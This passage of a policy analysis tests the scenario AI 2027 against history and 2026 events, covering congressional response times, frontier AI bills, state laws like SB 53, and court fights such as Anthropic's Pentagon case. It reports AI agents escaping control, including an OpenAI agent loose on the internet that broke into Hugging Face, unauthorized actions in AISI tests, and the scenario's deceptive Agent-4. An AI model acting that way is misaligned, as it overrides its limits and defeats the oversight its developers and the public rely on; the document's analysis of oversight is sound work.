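None of these exposures led to a binding change within two months. The quickest change, the Wyden amendment, took three months and mainly required a report. If Congress in the scenario had followed its 1975 timetable, both chambers would have set up their committees by the time superintelligence arrived, but the first public hearing would still have been seven months away.

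*AI 2027* says that the developments of 2027 could take up to about five times as long as the scenario describes. The two months could then become about ten. That would be enough time for a first restriction like those on TIA or the phone records, but every main law in the table took longer than ten months.

The White House in AI 2027 acts faster than any of these governments. It creates the Oversight Committee within weeks, much as Ford created the Rockefeller Commission 13 days after Hersh's story. In both cases the executive branch responded to a scandal by setting up a body it chose itself. Congress didn't accept Ford's commission as a substitute for its own inquiry, and it probably wouldn't accept the Oversight Committee as one either. But an inquiry that opens in November would be too late if the wrong decision about Agent-4 has already been made.

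### Why were some responses faster?

Some exposed programs ended within days or weeks. In July 2003 two senators publicized a plan by Poindexter's office for an online market where traders could bet on events such as assassinations and terrorist attacks. The Pentagon canceled it the next day. In March 1971 newspapers printed files that burglars had stolen from an FBI office in Pennsylvania. J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director, formally ended COINTELPRO about five weeks later, years before the Church Committee investigated it. The government stopped the Tuskegee study less than four months after the press exposed it in July 1972, though Congress took two years to pass a law on experiments with human subjects.

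In all three cases, officials in one agency or department could end the program with an order, and they no longer thought it was worth the trouble. The betting market hadn't opened, and the Tuskegee study had no serious defenders left. No foreign rival stood to gain much from any of the cancellations. In AI 2027, officials could also end OpenBrain's project with an order, but they still think it is worth the trouble, it is already running, it has serious defenders, and a foreign rival would gain much from its cancellation.

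Angola is a harder case for AI 2027. In 1975 the CIA was secretly arming two factions in the country's civil war, while the Soviet Union and Cuba backed a third. Newspapers reported on the operation that autumn. On December 19 the Senate voted 54–22 to cut off the money, the House agreed in January, and Ford signed the ban on February 9, 1976. Congress passed the ban despite the administration's warning that it would hand Angola to the Soviet side. Members had just watched the US lose in Vietnam and feared being drawn into another war.

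Congress can stop a secret program within months, even when a rival is ahead and the President objects. But in Angola it did so by refusing money, when a defense spending bill was already on the Senate floor. It also used spending bills against TIA and nearly did so against the phone records program. Congress couldn't stop OpenBrain by refusing money, so it would have to pass a law forbidding the work, which the President could veto. The executive branch has quicker tools, such as the export controls it imposed on Claude Fable 5 within three days.

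### Does exposure bring reform?

A critic of AI 2027 who expects the memo leak to save the situation has to believe that exposure leads to reform both reliably and quickly. The record gives some support to the belief that it does so reliably. Binding changes followed every real exposure in the table, FISA restrained the NSA for a generation, and the bulk collection of phone records ended. But people soon forget exposures that lead nowhere. In 2006, *USA Today* exposed the same phone records program that Snowden later did, and few people remember the story.

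AI 2027 shows government reacting late and leaving the project running, which fits the dates much better. It also fits the 2008 law and the classified annex, in which Congress gave legal cover to work the public thought Congress was restraining. "Ratification" is too strong a word for the other cases. The Atomic Energy Act took control of the bomb from the Army, against the wishes of the general who had led its development, and FISA required the NSA to get a judge's approval to wiretap people in the US.

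Fear might make legislators move faster in 2027, because a misaligned superintelligence would threaten them personally, whereas wiretapping threatened other people's privacy. But in the past, fear of foreigners has mostly helped secret programs. Soviet spying helped bring about the secrecy rules of 1946, and the September 11 attacks undid much of what the Church Committee had achieved. Both fears are present in AI 2027, and it isn't obvious which would have more influence.

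Timing matters more for OpenBrain than it did for the earlier programs. Congress took almost four years to pass FISA, but the law was still useful because the NSA was still there to regulate. If Agent-4 is misaligned and designs its own successor, a law passed a year later may come too late to have any effect. A leak would have to persuade someone who can act alone, as Hoover did in 1971, and in the scenario that means the President or the majority of a ten-member committee.

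## Would Congress act in time?

In *AI 2027*, Congress passes no law that binds OpenBrain before superintelligence arrives. Members of Congress learn about Agent-4 from the *New York Times* in October 2027 and issue subpoenas, and in the slowdown ending they vote for relief payments to displaced workers. The events of summer 2026 are a fair test of this forecast, because a leading company lost control of its models, the public soon found out, and politicians from both parties said they were alarmed.

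Most politicians in the scenario still underestimate AI in May 2027, but some real members of Congress were already taking the danger more seriously in April 2026. At a House roundtable that month, the Republican Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said "I don't have faith in this institution" and doubted that Congress would set guardrails.

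### Two months after Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder, which it suspected was an autonomous AI agent, had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. The agent had spent more than four days loose on the internet and had targeted a second AI company, according to a letter to Sam Altman published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). OpenAI apparently didn't notice until days after the intrusion. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on an OpenAI model had also taken two unauthorized actions involving real outside accounts during the institute's tests.

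Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI quickly. By August 3, Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, had asked Altman for a briefing, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). A week later, 29 House Democrats signed Greg Casar's letter, which called for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules. It listed 23 questions and gave OpenAI two weeks to answer, though the company had no legal duty to answer letters from members of Congress. Several of the questions would have been the right ones to ask OpenBrain. The members asked whether OpenAI was using the same models internally, how often its internal models had exceeded their authorized limits in the past year, and whether any had tried to weaken the company's control over future models.

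In mid-September, Congress was still arguing about whether to vote on AI legislation. Senator Adam Schiff wondered whether it was "asleep at the wheel" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day, reported that consensus was lacking and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

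*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) is dated September 16, exactly two months after Hugging Face's announcement. Saxena (2026) reported the next day in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. By comparison, superintelligence arrives about two months after the memo leak in AI 2027's race ending.

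On September 30, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Hawley and the Democrat Andy Kim. Congress had taken 11 weeks to get this far, while the Church Committee took almost nine months to hold its first public hearings. Kokotajlo told the senators that several groups of AI agents had gone rogue and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR had been able to investigate only one incident, with six days on the company's premises. So even after the exposure, outside investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Kokotajlo asked for far more transparency and for limits on how much computing power companies use for AI research and development. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power this way, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

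By December 4, 20 weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, Congress had passed no law in response. OpenAI had tightened its own security rules, and the White House had collected voluntary commitments from AI companies. By comparison, Congress took three months to place its first legal restriction on Total Information Awareness.

The comparison may be unfair to Congress, which had a summer recess and an election campaign during those weeks. The memo leak comes in October of a year without federal elections, and it frightens more people. Congress has also passed major laws within two months of a shock: the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks, a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed, and the first big pandemic relief package two weeks after the President declared an emergency. In each case, though, the administration wanted the law, which gave it money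 or power. A law to stop OpenBrain would restrain a project the President supports, and he could veto it. The relief payments in AI 2027 and the absence of a law against Agent-4 both fit this history well.

### Four bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models) were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth bill would ban superintelligence outright.

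| Bill | Main requirement | Does it reach internal use? | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private assessors check companies' safety work; no binding federal safety standards | Yes, in the July version | Trahan (Democrat); the Republican Jay Obernolte co-led the July version |
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve an advanced model before its release | The approval rule covers release | Schiff (Democrat) |
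| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet government safety standards, and government evaluators work inside the companies | Yes, with tests before internal deployment | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaws superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits | Yes, because it bans the systems themselves | Senator Bernie Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) |

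A rule that applies only to released models would miss most of what matters in AI 2027, because OpenBrain never releases Agent-2, Agent-3 or, before the crisis, Agent-4. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing this problem. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

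The bill's weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it on the first day of its new session, January 3, 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, seven months after superintelligence arrives in the race ending.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest rules apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The regulator would have 180 days to write its main rules and set up a confidential channel for reports. Large developers would have a year to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor. The biggest would also need a licensed private assessor to judge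 whether their safeguards were good enough. That requirement would not start until a year after the regulator had licensed the first assessor.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Its licensing system would also have to wait for a new regulator. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban in September, and the magazine *Reason* argued in November that it would criminalize today's AI. *Reason* also reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A more modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

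None of these bills was close to passing. A bill that hasn't become law when a Congress ends has to start again in the next one, and this Congress ends in the first days of January 2027. The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three regulatory bills with formal support from both parties, and it had one Republican supporter. Beyer was still asking experts for comments on its text when the sponsors published their outline, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

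### What companies already owe the states

OpenBrain would face some binding rules even if Congress did nothing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally escapes their oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. AI 2027 was published before SB 53 passed and includes no similar rules.

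SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but it defines them narrowly. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts even without an injury, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody physically, so OpenAI could have argued that SB 53 didn't require it to report the incident.

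New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the month OpenBrain decides to withhold Agent-2. Its final version closely follows SB 53, including the requirement for regular summaries of risks from internal use, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires outside audits.

These laws mostly produce information. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy by trusting companies to manage their risks and letting officials check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But Singer and colleagues see two gaps that matter in AI 2027. They think California still has to ensure it gets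 enough information about serious incidents, and that it needs a way to address recursive self-improvement.

State reporting can also leave the federal government uninformed. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for about a month before the federal government knew of it, according to policy analyst Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. California's SB 53 was already in force, but it doesn't require the state to share the companies' summaries with the federal government, and the public can't see them.

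### The fight over preemption

Congress could also weaken the existing rules by passing a federal law that overrides state laws, known as preemption. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which paired federal rules with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That same week, OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the main ideas in the three states' laws and then block states from regulating the same risks.

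In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) warned that a federal law could override state rules long before the federal replacement worked. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents they must report. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause made it worse than nothing. Anton Leicht disagreed, arguing that the bill would start building federal capacity that the country badly needs, and that waiting for a better Congress would waste time.

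The draft had too many opponents for this argument to matter much. Transformer reported that House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, Republican leaders were skeptical, and several AI safety groups opposed the draft. The industry group NetChoice objected that the audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

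The FRONTIER Act adopted the draft's safety rules in July with a narrower preemption clause. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause was aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If Congress had passed the July version immediately, California's rules could have lapsed before OpenBrain withheld Agent-2, while the federal requirement to publish a safety plan would not have started until July 2027. The gap Khan identified would have covered the scenario's most secretive months. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

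### Subpoenas from January

Democrats won the November 2026 midterms and take control of Congress in January 2027. The majority party chairs the committees, decides what they investigate, and controls their subpoenas. In the House, most chairs can issue subpoenas without the minority's consent. Casar and the other Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in August will therefore belong to the party that can compel answers, nine months before Congress issues subpoenas in AI 2027. This is the biggest difference between the scenario's Congress and the one that will sit in 2027.

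Committees still have to know what to ask for, but the August letter shows that members can ask about internal models without knowing their names. Although nobody in Congress knows about Agent-2 in January 2027, a subpoena for every serious incident involving an internal model would cover the theft of Agent-2 in February and the evidence against Agent-4 in September.

OpenBrain could respond slowly, or claim that the answers are classified once the government requires security clearances. If it refused to answer, Congress could vote to hold its leaders in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to a President who supports the company. Congress could also sue, but that often takes longer than the crisis in AI 2027 lasts. A public hearing may be more useful than a legal fight, because the public could learn something even from an executive's refusal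 to say whether the company's newest model has escaped its controls.

The new majority will have much less power to pass laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need votes from many Republicans besides Maloy. They could attach AI rules to a spending or defense bill that the President wants to sign, as earlier Congresses did with Total Information Awareness.

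Republicans and Democrats can also act together when China is involved. In early December 2026, while Republicans still controlled both chambers, House and Senate committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had reached China through a customer. He said he hadn't known of any diversion. Hashim and colleagues reported that more hearings were already scheduled and that subpoenas for Nvidia's board looked likely. In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's most valuable model in February 2027. If a committee found out, the scandal would be at least as serious as Nvidia's, and Republicans would have little reason to ignore it.

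### Money on both sides

AI 2027 doesn't mention campaign money, which could make either party less willing to fight AI companies. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival network, Public First, which supports safety rules. In June 2026, Transformer reported that both groups planned to support the same Republican, Kevin Hern of Oklahoma. It also reported that Leading the Future's nonprofit arm had admitted paying for fake social media accounts, including one that posed as an anti-AI activist and posted violent rhetoric. The group called the accounts parody. OpenAI said it didn't direct Leading the Future.

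Large donors are on both sides, so a legislator who votes for AI rules may lose one group's money but can hope for the other's. That makes it hard to argue that the industry has simply bought Congress's silence. The leading companies have also asked for regulation themselves, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain's trailing rivals ask for it. But the leading companies disagree about how strict it should be. Under OpenAI's June plan, the government would test each of the most capable models before release but could not block it, and the company could go ahead if the tests ran late. Eight days later, according to Khan, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Lobbying over this difference could delay a bill for months even if every company says it wants one.

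### Adding two laws to the scenario

The AI Futures Project recommends "scenario scrutiny" for policy proposals, which means writing out a concrete future in which a proposal takes effect and seeing whether it still works. One warning sign is a plan that succeeds only if at least one major actor behaves very differently than its incentives would suggest.

The table below applies SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act to the events of AI 2027. This generously assumes that the federal bill became law on July 22, 2026, the date on its text, and that state law stayed in force alongside it, as the revised bill would allow.

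| 2027 | In the scenario | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for internal use | No public report, because there is no release; California gets a confidential summary of the risks by about the end of March | The confidential federal channel opens by January 18, and the first summary is due by about April |
| February | China steals Agent-2 | No report, because nobody is hurt | OpenBrain reports the theft within 72 hours |
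| May | The contract with the Pentagon requires clearances | State duties give way where they strictly conflict with a federal contract | Summaries continue every three months |
| July | OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini | It publishes a report on that model | It publishes a similar report, and by July 22 a safety plan; it also has to hire an auditor |
| September | Researchers find evidence against Agent-4 | A report is due within 15 days, if the evidence meets the definition | A report is due within 72 hours, on the same condition; the Commerce Secretary can suspend internal use |
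| October | The memo leaks | California can sue for up to $1 million per violation | The Secretary can issue or renew an emergency order |
| December | Superintelligence arrives in the race ending | No further effect | The biggest companies still don't need a licensed assessor, and the first report to Congress is due on January 1, 2028 |

SB 53 would matter most early in the scenario. An honest summary of the safety team's January findings about Agent-2 would reach state officials outside the silo by about the end of March, at least three months before the public hears that OpenBrain has AGI. But OpenBrain writes the summary, California keeps it confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot order the company to stop. The exception for federal contracts is a more serious problem here than in most scenarios, because the White House controls OpenBrain mainly through a contract that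 it keeps amending.

In February, the FRONTIER Act's most useful provision would be an obscure one that lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports companies send to the federal regulator. The White House already knows about the theft of Agent-2, so a report to the Commerce Department would change little. But California's attorney general would also learn of the theft, and could sue to enforce the reporting rules. Officials might try to prevent this by classifying the reports.

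How both laws apply in September depends on how OpenBrain describes its evidence. Its leaders could argue that circumstantial signs of deception don't prove an incident. That would be difficult under the federal bill, which requires only facts that support a "reasonable belief". The company's own safety team finds the evidence strong enough to want Agent-4 shut down. The fine for staying silent would be up to $1 million a day, compared with the roughly $96 million a day OpenBrain earned in 2026.

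Only the FRONTIER Act's emergency power could stop Agent-4. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days, renewable, after a full written finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day and lead to criminal charges. On paper, this would move the decision from a committee that includes OpenBrain's leaders to an official who must give written reasons, inform Congress and defend the order in court. But the Secretary serves a President who wants OpenBrain to win the race against China. The plan therefore shows the AI Futures Project's warning sign, though less clearly after the leak, because by then the White House has begun to fear the technology.

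A later start would remove most of the other benefits. If the new Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on April 1, 2027, the regulator could take until September 28 to open the reporting channel, and the first summary of internal risks might not arrive until the end of December. The bill's main contribution in AI 2027 would then be its emergency power, as with the SAFE AI Act. Slower AI progress would help Congress more than a stricter bill would. At the pace Lifland and Kokotajlo measured for 2025, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029, and even the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would end about a year earlier.

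## Could courts or foreign regulators stop the project?

The weakest reason *AI 2027* gives for why the courts couldn't stop OpenBrain is that they are too slow. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days and a preliminary injunction within weeks, and the injunction can last until the case ends. To get an injunction, plaintiffs must show that they will probably win, that they would otherwise suffer harm money can't repair, and that the order would be fair and in the public interest. But judges can't start cases themselves, and for most of 2027 almost nobody outside the small group with access to the project's secrets knows there is anything to sue over.

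### Who could sue?

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has "standing", meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Secrecy makes such an injury hard to prove. In February 2013, just over three months before Snowden's documents came out, the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to dismiss a challenge to Section 702, the NSA surveillance law. The lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who had sued couldn't show that the agency was monitoring them.

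Fear of a catastrophe is an even weaker basis for a case. In March 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop American support for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists started the machine in September, before the judge ruled. She dismissed the case later that month, and in 2010 an appeals court agreed that the men had shown no credible threat of harm. Someone suing OpenBrain before the memo leak would also have little more than a theory, but after it they would have better evidence than the two men did, because the company's own researchers wrote the memo.

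| Who might sue | What they could claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citizens | The project endangers them | Judges reject injuries they consider speculative |
| Members of Congress | The President is bypassing Congress | The Supreme Court sharply limited such suits in 1997 |
| Employees who lose their posts in May 2027 | OpenBrain punished them for their politics | Judges seldom review decisions about security clearances |
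| State attorneys general | The company deceived consumers, broke state safety laws or created a public danger | They need evidence about systems it doesn't sell |
| Rival companies | The government has seized their property unlawfully | In the scenario, their leaders cooperate |
| OpenBrain | The government's demands exceed the law | It mostly wants what the government wants |

State attorneys general seem best placed to challenge the project in court. They can often demand documents before suing, they can enforce their states' laws without having been harmed themselves, and they don't work for the President. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. The eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that it encouraged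 delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

These suits concern a product the public uses and injuries that have already happened. Agent-2 has no customers to deceive or hurt. A similar suit over Agent-1 could still help, because the states could request internal records and might discover Agent-2 in them. But OpenBrain would fight requests that went beyond Agent-1, and disputes over documents can last longer than the nine months between January and the leak.

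### Fifty-five days in 1952

The Supreme Court's best-known ruling against a presidential takeover of private companies came during the Korean War, 55 days after the takeover. On April 8, 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies went to court that night. One judge refused to intervene the next day, but another, David Pine, blocked the seizure on April 29. An appeals court suspended his order a day later. On June 2, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the authority to seize the mills. He returned them, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

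At the speed of the 1952 steel case, a challenge to the forced merger in AI 2027's slowdown ending could reach a final ruling in time. If the President issued his order on November 1, 2027, the Supreme Court would decide by about December 26. But relying on this would be risky, because in 1952 the appeals court let the government keep the mills while the justices considered the case. Two months of AI research on rivals' computers would be harder to undo than the seizure of a steel mill.

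The law would also favor the President more than it did in 1952. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Five years before Truman tried a seizure, Congress had considered and rejected seizures as a way to settle strikes. The President in AI 2027 relies on the Defense Production Act, so the companies would have to show that his order exceeds what that law permits.

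### When the evidence is secret

The government could also try to end a case by invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued over the crash of a bomber that was testing secret equipment, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures but, according to the families, contained no real secrets.

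Losing one document may only weaken a case, but judges dismiss the whole suit if the parties can't argue it without secrets. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, sued over his detention by the CIA, which had mistaken him for a terrorist. Newspapers had covered his story in detail, and Germany's chancellor had discussed it in public. An American appeals court still upheld the dismissal of his suit in 2007, because the CIA couldn't have defended itself without revealing how it ran its operations. A case against OpenBrain might therefore be dismissed even though the memo had leaked.

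A department head has to claim the privilege formally, and a judge has to agree that disclosure would be dangerous. The privilege also can't easily cover a company's work before the government becomes involved. In January 2027, OpenBrain decides to withhold Agent-2, a month before it briefs the White House and four months before the clearance rule, so that period would be the easiest to litigate if anyone outside the company knew about it.

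### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The largest real court fight between the US government and an AI company began over a contract. Anthropic supplied the military with versions of Claude under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

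On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept his terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth issued the formal designations in early March under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

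| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Anthropic sues | March 9 | March 9 |
| Request to pause the government's action | Granted on March 26 | Refused on April 8 |
| Main ruling | August 27, for Anthropic on most claims | September 25, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

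Anthropic (2026) cited the March injunction, which had taken 17 days to obtain, in its brief to the appeals court. A similar order against OpenBrain 17 days after the memo leak might have come before the Oversight Committee's vote or soon after.

In her August ruling, Judge Rita Lin harshly criticized the government's only justification, a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company couldn't reach a model once the military had installed it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people can't inspect. They argued instead that the government didn't trust the company, citing its "increasingly hostile manner" in the press.

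The officials' behavior also undercut their case. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security just before he called it a danger. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

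Anthropic lost one argument that matters for AI 2027, though it won nearly everything else. It cited *Youngstown*, the decision that stopped Truman, to claim that Trump had no authority to order every agency to drop its products. Lin rejected the claim because Anthropic had not shown that the President clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. Other companies could lose on the same argument.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin explicitly allowed, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

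The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to pause the designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges weighed that harm against interfering with the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A group of 149 former judges had urged the court not to treat national security as an exception to ordinary judicial review, in a brief described by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026).

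After Lin's ruling, the Pentagon told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the remaining designation, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

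Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law. Anthropic also still had its California victory, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal it.

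The dispute shows that judges will check the executive over AI, even when officials invoke national security, but how far they go depends on the court and the law. The White House in AI 2027 could argue more strongly for deference than the Pentagon did, since in the scenario China has stolen a model and both countries have moved forces around Taiwan.

Both cases arose because Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand and lost business. OpenBrain accepts the government's contracts, clearances and committee, so neither has a reason to take the other to court. Even if they went to court, a victory for the company might not make anyone safer. If the White House had replaced OpenBrain's chief executive after the memo leak, and he had sued and won, the court would have returned control of Agent-4 to the person who wanted to keep using it.

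### Five chief executives who don't sue

According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, the forced merger depends on the leaders of the five rival companies cooperating instead of suing. The promise of a place in the merged project gives each a reason to cooperate, but all five have to do so. If each had an independent 20% chance of suing, there would be only a 33% chance that none of them did. For a merger without lawsuits to be more likely than not, each leader's chance of suing would have to be below about 13%. These figures are only a rough guide because the leaders' decisions would influence one another. Once four had joined, the fifth might fear being left out or see a chance to demand more.

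Amodei's response to the Pentagon suggests that 13% is low. Anthropic sued ten days after Trump's order, when it stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue. The rivals in AI 2027 would lose more, since their entire advanced AI projects are at stake. On the other hand, the government offered Anthropic no share of power, and the company still cooperated after suing. It briefed officials on Mythos before announcing it in April and later gave government partners access. The government can also exploit competition between companies. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

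The footnote mentions only chief executives as people who might sue, but shareholders could too. They could object that directors had given away valuable data centers for almost nothing. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a specialized court that can decide within weeks whether to halt a merger. The directors would reply that they were obeying a federal order, and the Defense Production Act protects companies from damages for doing so. But the more voluntary the deal looks, the weaker that defense becomes, and AI 2027 depends on the deal being largely voluntary.

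If the transfer were clearly compulsory, shareholders could argue that the government had taken private property without fair payment. That claim would probably bring them money years later rather than an injunction against the merger, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that judges generally shouldn't block a taking if the owner can sue for compensation afterward. The compensation could still make the merger much more expensive.

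States could challenge the merger as a threat to competition even if federal officials supported it. A group of them did this in 2019, suing to stop T-Mobile from buying Sprint, another phone company, and lost about eight months later. In AI 2027, a lawsuit filed at the time of the merger and lasting as long would end in July 2028, well after the merged project has built superhuman systems. A state would therefore need an early injunction, and the White House would tell the judge that any delay could let China take the lead.

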